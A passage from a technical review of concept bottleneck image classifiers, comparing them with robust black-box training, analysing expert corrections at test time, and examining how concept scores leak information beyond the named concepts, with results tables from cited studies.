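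| Training → test | Linear, before | Linear, after | Curves, before | Curves, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bed with cat → bed with dog | 90.6 | 76.4 | 91.2 | 91.2 |
| Bed with dog → bed with cat | 91.8 | 77.4 | 90.2 | 88.0 |
| Table with books → table with cat | 82.4 | 82.4 | 79.2 | 78.6 |
| Table with books → table with dog | 80.0 | 78.2 | 82.4 | 82.8 |
| Table with cat → table with dog | 82.2 | 77.2 | 82.2 | 80.2 |
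| Table with dog → table with cat | 83.2 | 77.2 | 83.6 | 78.0 |
| Average | 85.0 | 78.1 | 84.8 | 83.1 |

In the first row, the linear model's accuracy on beds fell from 78% to 0% without the concept "cat", while the accuracy of the model with curves fell from 87% to 82%. Bénard and colleagues conclude that the linear model had relied entirely on the shortcut.

That may be too strong, because the linear model got 78% of the beds right when the pictures showed dogs. Dogs may also score fairly high on "cat", or the concept may add a roughly constant amount to the bed score. CLIP's similarity scores typically lie between about 0.1 and 0.3, whether or not the concept is present. If the linear model uses these raw scores, a weight of 40 on "cat" adds at least about 4 to the bed score of every picture, and the rest of the model has adjusted to this. Deleting the concept removes that amount only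 from the bed score, so the model may never predict "bed". Refitting the model's constant term after the deletion would show how well the remaining concepts identify beds.

Either way, deleting concepts raised accuracy in only one of the table's 12 comparisons, by 0.4 points. In a similar test on CIFAR-10, with no shift, Bénard and colleagues removed from the linear model 13 concepts that plainly did not belong, such as "horse's foot" as evidence for a frog, and its accuracy fell from 96.4% to 85.1%. Their own model had only five such concepts, and removing them lowered its accuracy from 96.2% to 95.1%. The lists are useful for finding a fault, but the model may need retraining to fix it. Alternatively, an expert can correct concepts one image at a time without changing the model.

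Results on Waterbirds are further evidence that a bottleneck alone offers little protection against misleading backgrounds. Most birds in the training set appear against their usual background, but the test set removes this link. Bénard and colleagues tested a linear bottleneck and their own design, using a list of 533 concepts taken from the CUB attributes and a more general set. With three concepts per class, the linear bottleneck's accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 54%, barely better than guessing, while their design reached 69%. With ten concepts per class, the figures were 68% and 70%.

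### Robust training without concepts

A black box with standard training is a weak baseline when cues are misleading. Researchers have developed training methods designed to help black boxes handle such cues, and a fair case for concepts has to show that concept models outperform black boxes trained with those methods.

Group reweighting divides the training set into groups by answer and cue, such as indoor cats, outdoor cats, indoor dogs and outdoor dogs. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all images, so the large groups dominate. Group reweighting minimises

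(1/G) · Σ_g (average loss in group g)

where G is the number of groups, so that each group counts equally. A stricter version minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst. In the MetaShift test with 1% exceptions, only 17 of the 1,700 images break the pattern, and reweighting would make each of them count about 99 times as much as an ordinary image.

Last-layer retraining begins with a network trained in the usual way on data that contain the misleading cue. It keeps the network's features and fits a new final layer on a small set of images in which the cue and the answer are unrelated. The idea is that the network has usually learned to represent the bird as well as the background, and only the final layer puts too much weight on the background.

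KnoBo does roughly the reverse. Its concept predictors are trained on separate data and its final layer on the confounded data. That may be part of why it performed poorly on some X-ray datasets, since the final layer can still rely on concepts that correlate with age or position.

The evidence on the black-box methods is mixed. Yang and colleagues cite several studies in which reweighting and related methods did no better than ordinary training, and others in which refitting the last layer or a few layers was enough on the standard test sets. They did not run either method on their own ten datasets. Their linear probe fits a last layer, but it does so on the confounded images, so it is exposed to the same misleading cues.

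The more basic difficulty is that these methods need counterexamples, and the datasets that favour concepts most strongly have none. In the TravelingBirds training set, each species appears with only one type of scene, so the set contains 200 of the 40,000 possible combinations of 200 species and 200 scene types. In the medical datasets, each diagnosis comes from only one group of patients. Without exceptions, there is nothing to give more weight to, and last-layer retraining would need new images from outside the training set. Concept labels help here by adding information about which parts of the image matter, which the training images alone cannot provide.

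If exceptions do exist, the choice depends on what each method requires. Reweighting requires someone to name the misleading cue and label it in every training image. Last-layer retraining requires a small balanced set. A bottleneck model requires a list of concepts that leaves out the cue, and either concept labels or a pretrained network that can supply them. The bottleneck model can protect against a cue nobody has thought of, provided none of the concepts carries it.

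A direct comparison would have to give each method the same images and a similar amount of labelling. None of the tests described here does that. Koh and colleagues compared their bottleneck models with a standard model, Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar compared theirs with a linear probe, and Bénard and colleagues, in their 2026 experiments, compared bottleneck models with each other. The MetaShift cats and dogs would be a good place to begin, at the settings with 1%, 7% and 13% exceptions, where all the methods can run.

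The methods can also be combined, because the second stage of a bottleneck model is a last layer and can be refitted on balanced data. For the cats and dogs, that means estimating at most 25 weights per class, compared with 512 for a linear probe on CLIP's features. Estimating fewer weights could matter a great deal when there are only 17 exceptions to learn from.

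## The case for concepts when an expert can correct them at test time

An expert can correct a concept for one image without changing the model, whereas deleting a faulty concept changes the model for every image. In simulations, a few corrections per image remove a large share of a bottleneck model's errors. The value of that gain depends on who makes the corrections and what that person could have done without the bottleneck.

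### How a correction changes the answer

For the knee X-rays, both the concepts and the grade are numbers, so a correction replaces one number with another. Koh and colleagues do it in four steps:

1. The first stage, g, predicts the ten findings. Each is on a standardised scale, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over the training data.
2. The expert supplies the true reading for one finding, converted to the same scale. If bone spur size had a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.8 in training, a reading of 2 becomes (2 − 0.5)/0.8 ≈ 1.9.
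3. This value replaces the predicted one, and the other nine predictions stay as they were.
4. The second stage, f, computes a new grade from the ten values.

The order of corrections is the same for every test X-ray and is set in advance using validation data. Each of the ten findings is corrected by itself, and the findings are ranked by how much the correction improves the grade prediction. The ranking ignores overlap between findings, so two neighbouring bone spurs can both rank near the top even if one adds little once the other is known.

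Correcting an attribute in the bird photographs takes an extra step. In the sequential and joint models, f takes a raw score for each attribute, which a sigmoid function turns into a probability. The true labels are 0 and 1, but a score of 0 corresponds to a probability of 50% and a score of 1 to only 73%, so copying in a 0 for "absent" would treat the attribute as equally likely to be present or absent. Koh and colleagues instead use the scores that g gave the attribute across the training photographs, replacing its score with their 95th percentile if the attribute is present and their 5th if it is absent.

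This rule probably works poorly for rare attributes. An attribute shared by ten of the 200 species is present in about 5% of the photographs, so the 95th percentile of its scores is close to the lowest score among the birds that have it. The independent model avoids this problem because its f learned from 0s and 1s, so it can take the expert's value directly.

Many of the 112 attributes, such as "red wings" and "black wings", describe the same property. Koh and colleagues sort the attributes into 28 groups and correct a whole group at once, assuming that a person asked about the wings would name their colour.

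### Results from 2020

On the X-rays, correcting two of the ten findings lowered the root mean square error from above 0.4 to about 0.3, cutting the squared error nearly in half. The standard model's root mean square error was 0.441.

The independent model had the highest error of the three bottleneck models before any corrections. It had the lowest once an expert corrected all ten findings, because its f had learned from true values like those the expert supplies.

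Joint training can make corrections useless. When Koh and colleagues lowered the weight on the concept loss from 1 to 0.01, correcting the concepts slightly raised the error. For example, if the unit for bone spurs ends up on a scale where 0.3 represents a large spur, an expert who enters 3 gives the label predictor f a value ten times larger than any in its training data.

A linear f gained less from corrections than the three-layer network did, although the two had similar errors beforehand. Koh and colleagues don't explain this. The rule linking findings to grades may have steps in it, such as the one from "possible" to "definite" spurs. Noise in the predicted concepts would blur those steps, so a linear f would do about as well as the network until exact values replaced the predictions.

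On CUB, corrections also lowered the error substantially, but only after Koh and colleagues had corrected several groups of concepts. They picked the groups at random, so many corrections had no bearing on the bird in the picture. In *Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024), Singhi, Kim and colleagues needed 13 corrections per photograph to raise their basic bottleneck model from about 68% accuracy to 90%.

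The independent model again gained most. Koh and colleagues suspected that the percentile rule was limiting the other models' gains, so they trained a joint model whose f takes probabilities instead of raw scores. It gained more from corrections, but its error without them rose from 0.199 to 0.224. A model that gains more from an expert's corrections may therefore be less accurate without them.

### Choosing which concept to ask about

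The main limit on corrections is the expert's time, so the order in which the expert checks concepts matters. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shin, Jo and colleagues, 2023) compares several ways of choosing the next concept. The simplest alternative to random choice picks the concept whose predicted probability is closest to 0.5.

| Order of corrections on CUB | Single attributes needed to halve the error | Groups needed to halve the error |
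|---|---|---|
| Random | 43 of 112 | 11 of 28 |
| Most uncertain first | 12 of 112 | 7 of 28 |

After an expert had corrected 20 attributes one at a time, the error had fallen by less than 4 points when the attributes were chosen at random and by more than 16 when they were chosen by the uncertainty rule. The rule's advantage is much smaller when the expert corrects groups of attributes, with a reduction of 11 points against 7 for random choice. Groups are the more realistic case, because an expert who looks at a wing would report its color rather than answer a separate question about each possible color.

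Uncertainty alone can waste questions. If a model can't decide between two sparrows that differ only in crown colour, a doubtful leg colour doesn't matter. Another rule of Shin and colleagues therefore scores each concept by how far its true value is likely to move the answer:

(1 − p) · D(ŷ₀ ‖ ŷ) + p · D(ŷ₁ ‖ ŷ)

Here ŷ holds the current class probabilities, ŷ₀ and ŷ₁ are the probabilities after setting the concept to 0 or 1, and D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. For 112 concepts, the rule needs 226 runs of f per photograph, including the final prediction, but these take little compute when f is a single layer. The rule was the best practical one on SkinCon, a set of skin-disease images with concepts labelled by medical experts, although its lead over random choice was smaller than the gains on CUB.

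Shin and colleagues also divided a fixed total of corrections unevenly across a batch of photographs. This worked better than giving each photograph the same number, since the easy ones need little help.

Answers also differ in price. A non-expert can spot a support device on a chest X-ray, while other findings need a radiologist. Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models*, choose the concept with the highest value of

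α · uncertainty + β · importance − γ · cost

and tune the three weights on validation data. For CheXpert, a large collection of chest X-rays, they consulted medical experts and set the cost of a finding at 1, 3 or 10. Including the cost gave better results for the same total spending.

Their abstract gives a gain of 5–10% over competing methods after five questions, while their results section gives 20–25% over any fixed order. These figures are hard to reconcile, because a fixed order is one of the competing methods. Their importance measure also has a flaw, at least as printed. It averages the probability of the leading answer over the concept's possible values and takes the difference from the current probability. Suppose "yes" would raise that probability from 0.5 to 0.9 and "no" would lower it to 0.1, with both equally likely. The average is 0.5, so the importance is zero, even though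 the question is very useful. The rule of Shin and colleagues averages the sizes of the changes, so increases and decreases can't cancel.

A greedy policy that uses the right answers to pick each question did noticeably better than Chauhan and colleagues' policy on all three of their datasets, so better rules may exist. A more serious doubt is whether a person could answer the questions their policy picks. For one photograph in CUB, it asked about the colour under the tail, which was in shadow, and the shape of the wings, which were folded. A model is uncertain about such attributes because the photograph doesn't show them. The simulation takes the answers from the species-level label, but a person looking at the same photograph might not be able to answer.

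### Updating related concepts after a correction

In an ordinary bottleneck model, correcting "white wings" leaves the prediction for "white belly" unchanged, although the two often occur together. Singhi and colleagues add a small network that uses the concept values after each correction to update the remaining predictions, while keeping the expert's values fixed. They train it by simulating sequences of corrections and minimising the average concept loss over all steps. They can add it to a trained bottleneck model without retraining the rest.

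On CUB, the sequential model reached its highest accuracy, 93.9%, after about 16 corrections with this realignment and about 24 without it. On Animals with Attributes 2, a set of animal photographs with 85 attributes, realignment reduced the number of corrections needed to reach 98% from 19 to 12. On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, the gain was small.

In both datasets with large gains, every image of a class has the same concept labels. Once a few attributes have narrowed a bird down to a handful of species, those species determine most of its other attributes. A realignment network can learn this pattern from the training labels, even though real birds of one species vary. The gains may therefore be smaller where attributes differ between images, as they do in CelebA.

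Singhi and colleagues summarise their results by the area under the curve of accuracy against corrections. Dividing the CUB areas by the 28 groups gives roughly the average accuracy over the whole sequence of corrections:

| Model on CUB | Without realignment | With realignment |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential bottleneck | 87.9% | 89.7% |
| Concept embedding model | 90.1% | 91.4% |
| Joint bottleneck | 92.2% | 93.2% |
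| Independent bottleneck | 94.8% | 95.7% |

A concept embedding model represents each concept by a vector instead of a single number, which lets more information through. Realignment improved every model by one or two points, but the independently trained model did better without it than any other model did with it, so the training method mattered more on this dataset. Realignment also helped less when the corrections at test time followed a different policy from the one in training. That could be a problem with real experts, who may prefer to choose their own corrections.

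*Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) reaches the same goal with a probability distribution. The model predicts a mean μ for each concept score and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how the scores vary together. If the expert sets score i to the value v, the expected value of score j becomes

μ_j + (Σ_ji / Σ_ii) · (v − μ_i)

Suppose the scores for black wings and a black back each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8. Raising the wing score by 2 then raises the back score by 1.6. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) notes that the distribution's confidence region can also guide the choice of corrected values.

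These methods use only the information in the named concepts. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) models the concepts together with extra variables for the information they miss, so a correction can update both. Otherwise, the extra variables could still support the original mistake.

### What the simulated expert knows

When an expert corrects every concept in an independent model, the prediction becomes f(c) and no longer depends on the image. The remaining error measures how well the concept labels determine the answer.

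After correcting every concept, Shin and colleagues found an error of 0% on CUB, as the voted labels guarantee, but about 29% on SkinCon. In synthetic data where they hid half of the relevant concepts, about 13% error remained. On CelebA, the bottleneck model of Singhi and colleagues stayed below 38% accuracy with every concept corrected. CUB is therefore an unusually favourable case for corrections. On SkinCon, corrections even raised the error of sequential and joint models, whichever rule chose the concepts. Shin and colleagues suspect leakage, meaning that the predicted concept values carried extra information about the class, which the expert's yes/no values would have removed.

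The X-ray labels favour the simulated expert in another way. Some labels are zeros filled in from the patient's grades. For these, the simulated expert enters 0, but a real radiologist who noticed a faint bone spur might enter 1. Some of the drop to 0.3 may depend on this.

Hidden body parts are a problem for any simulation of expert corrections. In the main text, Koh and colleagues say they replace an attribute only if the part is visible, but their appendix describes setting invisible attributes to 0. Shin and colleagues tested the effect of such zeros on CUB photographs for which the model had already predicted every concept correctly. Corrections should not have changed the error, but it rose with each one, to more than seven times its starting value. A black tern still has black wings when they are out of view, so a 0 wrongly records them as not black. Leaving the model's own prediction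 in place is safer when a part is hidden.

### Corrections from real people

Unlike simulated experts, people make mistakes, and the predictions can be sensitive to these mistakes. Shin and colleagues report that a single wrong concept raises the species error on CUB by 25%.

CUB's original labels suggest how often a person would be wrong. They agree with the voted labels on only about 82% of image-attribute pairs, while the independent bottleneck model agrees on 96.6%. A worker who overwrote every predicted concept would raise the concept error about fivefold. The species predictions would then depend only on the worker's answers. Saralajew and colleagues got at most 37.5% accuracy from such answers, while the independent model gets 76% without any correction.

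A worker can still help if the questions are well chosen. A worker with an 18% error rate improves on a concept prediction only when the model's confidence in it is below 82%, assuming that the model's probabilities are accurate and that the worker is equally reliable on every question. The second assumption is doubtful, because a blurred or hidden part is hard for both the worker and the model to identify.

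Some of the workers' disagreement reflects real differences between birds of the same species. Most black terns in CUB have black underparts, so the voted label is "black" for all of them, but a few have white underparts. Shin and colleagues found that correcting the underparts concept for these few birds helps only if the expert enters "black". An expert who enters "white", as the photograph shows, can make the species prediction wrong.

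Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, studied corrections from people who are unsure. They first simulated doubt by replacing definite concept values with probabilities. Models trained only on definite labels gained much less from these corrections, even when the doubt was mild. Training on uncertain labels restored part of the gain, but too much uncertainty in training did harm.

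The workers who labeled CUB could mark their confidence as "guessing", "probably" or "definitely". Using these marks means turning "probably" into a number, and the choice of number sometimes changed the accuracy greatly. Each mark also applies to a whole group of concepts, such as all the beak shapes. A worker who is "probably" right about a dagger-shaped beak may be certain that it isn't round and unsure only whether it is pointed. Spreading the doubt over every shape made the corrections much less useful.

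To get better data, Collins and colleagues recruited 89 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Each described two birds on all 28 attribute groups, giving a probability to every value they found plausible, such as 70% dagger-shaped and 30% pointed. This produced 4,984 answers. The participants tended to give too little probability to unlikely values and too much to likely ones, and a few were badly calibrated.

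When Collins and colleagues used these answers as corrections, the models handled them poorly. Some answers changed a wrong species prediction to the right one, but others did the reverse, even though the policy that chose the concepts had access to the right answer. Training on uncertain labels reduced the damage but did not remove it.

This test was harsher than normal use. The models had consistently got about half of the photographs wrong, and the participants were not bird experts. The participants also never interacted with a model, since Collins and colleagues collected their answers first and entered them afterwards. A participant who could see the model's prediction might have corrected it only where it looked wrong, or trusted it too much.

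A model that responds more to an expert's corrections can also be hurt more by the expert's mistakes. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) scores how well the internal features behind each concept match that concept and how much of the evidence for it they contain. Models with higher scores gained more from right corrections and lost more from wrong ones.

### Black boxes that accept corrections

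A standard model has no concept layer, but its internal activations often contain information about concepts. Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, use these activations to make a trained black box correctable. The method requires concept labels only for a small validation set.

First they train a probe q, a small model that predicts the concepts from the activations z at one layer. When an expert supplies concept values c′, they search for new activations z′ that minimise

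λ · L_concept(q(z′), c′) + d(z, z′)

where d is the distance between the old and new activations, and λ sets how strongly z′ must match the expert's values. The rest of the network then computes the answer from z′. For a single concept and a linear probe w · z, the closest activations with the probe value t are

z′ = z + (t − w · z) · w / ‖w‖²

so the correction moves the activations along the probe's direction, just far enough to reach t.

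The later layers may not use that direction, so Laguna and colleagues also fine-tuned them to predict the right answer from corrected activations. They tested both versions on synthetic data, animal photographs and chest X-rays. The X-ray collection, MIMIC-CXR, has 14 labels taken from radiologists' reports. The network predicts one of these, whether there is any finding, and the other 13 are the concepts. The table gives accuracy without corrections, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the effect of correcting concepts.

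| Model on MIMIC-CXR | Score without corrections | Effect of corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Black box | 0.789 | No gain |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.765 | Gain |
| Bottleneck added to the trained black box | 0.801 | Slight gain, none or a loss |
| Black box fine-tuned for corrections | 0.808 | Larger gain than the joint bottleneck |

The fine-tuned black box was more accurate than the joint bottleneck model with and without corrections. It also did better on the animal photographs and on synthetic data with incomplete concepts. On synthetic data with complete concepts, the two were about equal. So a model can use an expert's corrections without a concept bottleneck, although it still needs some concept labels.

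The joint model was the only bottleneck trained from the start in these comparisons, and joint models do not gain the most from corrections on OAI and CUB. Laguna and colleagues report that the training method made little difference on their synthetic data with complete concepts, but an independent model would have been a stronger baseline on the X-rays. Corrections are also unusually informative in the X-ray task, because the expert supplies the individual findings and the label, whether an X-ray shows any finding, is close to a summary of them.

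Laguna and colleagues also tried a simpler design, in which the final layers receive the concept values as extra inputs, with 0.5 for any that are unknown. Like the network in the theoretical argument, this one is unconstrained and has access to the expert's answers. But it scored only 0.773 on the X-rays without corrections, and corrections improved it little or not at all. Only its final layers were trained, on the small validation set, so the result is weak evidence about a network that learns to use such inputs from the beginning.

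### The expert without a bottleneck

A person who can correct concepts may also be able to give the answer. These experiments include neither an expert working alone nor an expert who sees a black box's answer and overrides it when it looks wrong. Laguna and colleagues acknowledge that a specialist may simply override a prediction, but reply that the link between concepts and answer is often non-linear and may be unknown to the user.

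Their reply is convincing for birds. Most people can see that a belly is red but can't name the species, and a bottleneck model can infer the species from such attributes. But they could also use an identification key, such as the online tool that supplied CUB's attributes, which does this without an image model. The case for the bottleneck model therefore needs evidence that its own concept predictions save the user questions or catch the user's mistakes.

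Overriding the model's prediction makes more sense when the expert can name the bird. Suppose the independent bottleneck model makes 24 errors per 100 photographs and seven group corrections per photograph halve them, in line with the results of Shin and colleagues. Reaching 12 errors then takes 700 answers. The standard model starts at 17.5 errors, and an ornithologist could also bring it down to about 12 by naming the species in 31 of the 100 photographs, picked at random. She would probably need to name even fewer if she were sent the photographs on which the standard model is least certain. Both calculations assume that the person makes no mistakes.

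Laguna and colleagues' reply is much weaker for the knee X-rays. A radiologist must look at the X-ray to supply the findings, and the findings define the grade, so grading the knee herself would take little extra time. Koh and colleagues suggest that a radiologist working with a bottleneck model might still do better than either alone. Most of their corrected values come from a single reader, and similar networks agree with the consensus grade about as well as an individual radiologist does. They add that showing this would take careful human studies. Such a study would have radiologists grade the same X-rays alone, with a black box whose grade they can override, and with a bottleneck model whose findings they can correct, and would record the time and error in each case.

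## Whether the gains come from the concept labels or from the bottleneck

Unlike the standard model of Koh and colleagues, their bottleneck models train on concept labels and predict the answer from the concepts alone. Either difference could explain a gain in accuracy. Ten findings per knee X-ray give a network much more to learn from than one grade does, and a network can use them without a bottleneck by predicting the findings and the grade from the same internal features.

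Without concept labels, black-box networks seem to learn the concepts only partly. Koh and colleagues fitted linear classifiers and regressions to predict the concepts from the internal layers of their black-box models. For the X-rays, the average concept error was 0.68, against 0.53 for the bottleneck models, on a scale where always guessing the average gives about 1. For the birds, it was 0.093 against 0.034. Training with concept labels therefore gave the networks information about the concepts that they had not learned from the answers alone.

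### The multitask control

The multitask model of Koh and colleagues predicts the answer directly from its last layer, and an extra loss trains that layer's activations to predict the concepts.

On the bird photographs, the model trained with concept labels but no bottleneck had the lowest error, at 0.162, compared with 0.175 for the standard model and 0.199 for the best bottleneck model. Adding the concept labels removed about 1.3 errors per 100 photographs, and forcing the answer through the concepts then added 3.7.

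On the X-rays, the error fell from 0.441 for the standard model to 0.425 for the multitask model and 0.418 for the sequential and joint bottlenecks. The multitask model therefore achieved about 70% of the improvement without a bottleneck. The remaining 0.007 is smaller than the multitask model's margin of ±0.010, so it may be due to chance.

Koh and colleagues then dropped the multitask model because an expert can't correct it. As a result, this control is missing from the two experiments where it would matter most, the one with smaller training sets and the one with changed backgrounds (TravelingBirds).

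Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, ran something close to the same control on more datasets. Their hybrid model has a layer with one unit per concept plus 50 to 200 free units without concept labels. Their black box has the same architecture but is trained without the concept loss, so the difference in accuracy between the two is the effect of the labels. The difference between the hybrid and the plain bottleneck is the effect of removing the free units. The table gives accuracy in per cent and both effects in percentage points.

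| Dataset | Black box | Hybrid | Plain bottleneck | Effect of labels | Effect of removing free units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 71.18 | 73.65 | 70.97 | +2.5 | −2.7 |
| CUB, a quarter of the concept groups | 71.42 | 72.13 | 56.46 | +0.7 | −15.7 |
| Animals with Attributes 2 | 89.20 | 88.18 | 87.52 | −1.0 | −0.7 |
| Same, a tenth of the concepts | 89.33 | 89.39 | 76.28 | +0.1 | −13.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 80.79 | 79.12 | 76.97 | −1.7 | −2.2 |
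| CelebA | 25.39 | 35.43 | 24.18 | +10.0 | −11.3 |

Removing the free units lowered accuracy on every dataset, and by more than ten points where the concept list was short. The labels helped on some datasets and hurt on others, mostly by small amounts. The comparison slightly favours the black box because Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tuned it only for accuracy, but tuned the concept models for accuracy over a whole sequence of expert corrections.

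CelebA is the exception because of how its task was built. Each class is a combination of eight yes/no facial attributes, and six of those attributes are the concepts. The class label already determines all six, so the concept labels add no information about any particular face, but they do show how the classes are built from attributes. Without them, a network has to learn up to 256 classes as if they were unrelated. The voted labels for birds probably help in the same way, by showing which species share traits such as black wings.

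### Models with a bypass and little data

Opsahl and Antun compared their bypass models with a plain bottleneck and a standard network at several training-set sizes, using CUB and ConceptShapes, a synthetic dataset they made for the purpose. The bypass models were generally the most accurate on both datasets, which Opsahl and Antun attribute to better use of the information in small datasets. The standard network had no concept labels, and the plain bottleneck had the labels but no bypass, so the result suggests that the labels help and that the bottleneck constraint reduces accuracy. The comparison did not include a multitask model, which would have shown whether the answer needs to use the concept predictions.

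Each ConceptShapes image contains two shapes, and the class is the pair, such as "triangle-rectangle". The concepts are other properties, including the shapes' colour, their outlines and the background. The main experiment uses nine concepts. Each takes the value typical of the image's class with 98% probability, so all nine match the class in about 83% of the images (0.98⁹). A strict bottleneck has to infer the shapes from these properties, while a model with a bypass can also use the shapes themselves, so the dataset's design favours a bypass.

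Opsahl and Antun describe the concept predictions on CUB as about as good as random guessing. An advantage for the bypass models there can hardly come from predicting the concepts correctly. The concept loss may instead have acted as a second species label.

### How a concept score can carry the answer

The plain bottleneck in these comparisons may not restrict information much, because most bottleneck models pass unrounded concept scores to the answer stage, and these scores can leak information beyond the concepts themselves.

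Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, built a case in which the concepts are useless by construction. The task is to say whether a handwritten digit is odd or even. The two concepts are "is a 4" and "is a 5", and the data contain no 4s or 5s, so the correct concept values are always no and no. Here is how scores could still give the answer away, with invented numbers:

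| Digit | Score for "is a 4" | Score for "is a 5" | Rounded | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.08 | 0.01 | no, no | odd |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.06 | no, no | odd |
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.01 | no, no | even |
| 6 | 0.02 | 0.02 | no, no | even |

A 9 looks a little like a 4, and a 3 looks a little like a 5. The rule "odd if either score is above 0.05" gets all four digits right, although every concept prediction is correct and provides no information about the answer.

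In the real experiment, the answer stage reached 69% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Mahinpei and colleagues trained the stages sequentially, so the concept stage was never trained to tell odd from even. Their explanation is that a concept score measures how far an image lies from the boundary between "4" and "not 4", and this distance also tracks general differences among the images. The score for "is a 4" correlated at −0.72 with the main direction of variation among the images, and that direction alone predicts odd or even with 86% accuracy.

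Rounding the scores to yes or no removes most of this information. On two synthetic datasets whose concepts say nothing about the answer, *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports high accuracy with unrounded scores and accuracy near 0.5 with rounded ones. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) claims that a bottleneck with rounded concepts and a separately trained concept stage can't leak by definition. But Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random, meaningless yes/no concepts can capture a good deal about the images, since the pattern of answers narrows down what kind of image it is. Both can be right if the concepts are few and predicted accurately, but long lists of rounded concepts may still leak.

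### Joint models that match a black box

Joint training makes leakage worse because the task loss pushes the concept layer to encode any information that helps predict the answer. Mahinpei and colleagues tested this with three independent yes/no concepts and an answer that is yes when at least two of the concepts are yes. They trained a joint model with labels for only two of the three concepts.

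The score is the probability that a random "yes" case is ranked above a random "no" case, with ties counting half. If both known concepts are yes, the answer is yes, and if both are no, the answer is no. Cases with one of each are undecided, and they make up half of the "yes" cases and half of the "no" cases. A random pair is therefore tied a quarter of the time, so the best possible score from the two true concepts is 1 − 1/4 × 1/2 = 0.875. A network trained on those two concepts scored exactly 0.875. The joint model scored 0.999, so it must have received information about the third concept through the units named after the other two.

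Adding a free unit for the missing concept did not remove unwanted information from the units for the named concepts. The free unit did not reliably learn the missing concept, and it sometimes carried information about the other two concepts.

The same thing happens on the knee X-rays. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn As Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained bottleneck models with each of the ten findings, one at a time, and compared them with models that predict the grade from the radiologist's reading of the same finding. The table gives the error in the grade.

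| Model | Average over the ten one-finding models | Range | All ten findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint bottleneck | 0.47 | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.64 | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent bottleneck | 0.68 | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| True readings | 0.69 | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

A joint model with a single finding had an error close to the standard model's 0.441, although the true finding predicts the grade badly. The grade is one number, so one unit can encode it, whichever finding the unit is labelled as. The joint model used the concept weight λ = 1, which Koh and colleagues had chosen because it kept concept accuracy high. The independent model behaved as a bottleneck should, with errors close to those obtained by predicting the grade from the true findings. Margeloiu and colleagues suggest that it may be the only version that works as intended.

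A joint model can match a black box even if its concepts are insufficient for the task. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace this to the training objective. The concept loss requires each unit to predict its concept but doesn't prevent it from encoding other information. In the extreme, one unit could encode the entire input and still have a perfect concept score.

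In two synthetic image sets, MPI3D and Shapes3D, the task is to name an object's shape, and the named concepts are weak predictors of it. The plain bottleneck was 99.9% and 100% accurate, like the standard network. Two designs that predict the answer from yes/no concept values reached about 24% and 30%. Nearly all of the plain bottleneck's accuracy came from information that its concepts don't express.

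They also measured how much the concept layer reveals about properties left off the list, such as an object's horizontal position, beyond what the true concepts reveal. On MPI3D, the layer removed 28% of the uncertainty about that property, compared with 35% for the standard network. On Shapes3D, the figures were 18% and 46%. Concept supervision removed some of this extra information, but far from all of it.

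Leakage was much smaller on the photograph datasets with human labels. On CUB, with only 12 attribute groups as concepts, the corresponding figure was 3.8% for both models. The bottleneck and the standard network were also about equally accurate, at 77.6% and 77.4%.

Low leakage scores can mislead too. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), an energy-based design scored almost zero on two published leakage measures, far below the plain bottleneck, because it predicts the answer directly from the image and hardly uses its concepts. The measures compare predicted concepts with true ones, so they don't detect information that bypasses the concept layer.

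*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* distinguishes leaked information about the answer from leaked information about other concepts, and notes that the second kind can be useful as internal error correction. For example, if the score for "black back" also reflects whether the wings are black, the answer stage is partly protected against a mistake in either concept.

### The case for a strict bottleneck

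For accuracy on ordinary inputs, the evidence so far favours the multitask model or a bypass. The argument for a strict bottleneck is based on its usefulness to people who want to understand or correct the concepts.

Opsahl and Antun attacked plain bottleneck models with changes to test images that were too small to notice. The changes altered the predicted class but left every concept prediction the same. The attack worked on 57.4% of CUB images and on 35.5% and 26.6% of images in two versions of ConceptShapes. It would be impossible if the answer stage received only yes/no values, since the same concepts would always give the same class.

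Almudévar and colleagues propose a stricter loss. It adds a penalty, with weight γ, that pulls each concept unit towards a fixed value set by the true concept, +3 for present and −3 for absent. This penalizes any variation that the concept doesn't explain. With a high γ, the measured leakage on the two synthetic sets fell to zero, and accuracy fell to 24.9% and 30.1%. On CUB, accuracy was 77.6% for the plain bottleneck, 73.5% with a high γ and 78.3% with a low γ, so a small penalty did not reduce accuracy there.

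The gain appeared when concepts were corrected, and it was largest for models with a low or medium γ. On CIFAR-10 and CUB, correcting many concepts sometimes raised the plain bottleneck's error, because overwriting a unit also erased unnamed information that the answer stage relied on. On Animals with Attributes 2, where all the models leaked little, the designs performed almost identically.

### Leakage poisoning

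A bypass causes a different problem when the input is unlike the training data. Suppose an X-ray is noisy but still readable, and a radiologist corrects every finding. In a strict bottleneck, the answer then depends only on her values. If the model has a bypass, the noisy image also affects the answer, and the answer stage was not trained on such signals. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this leakage poisoning.

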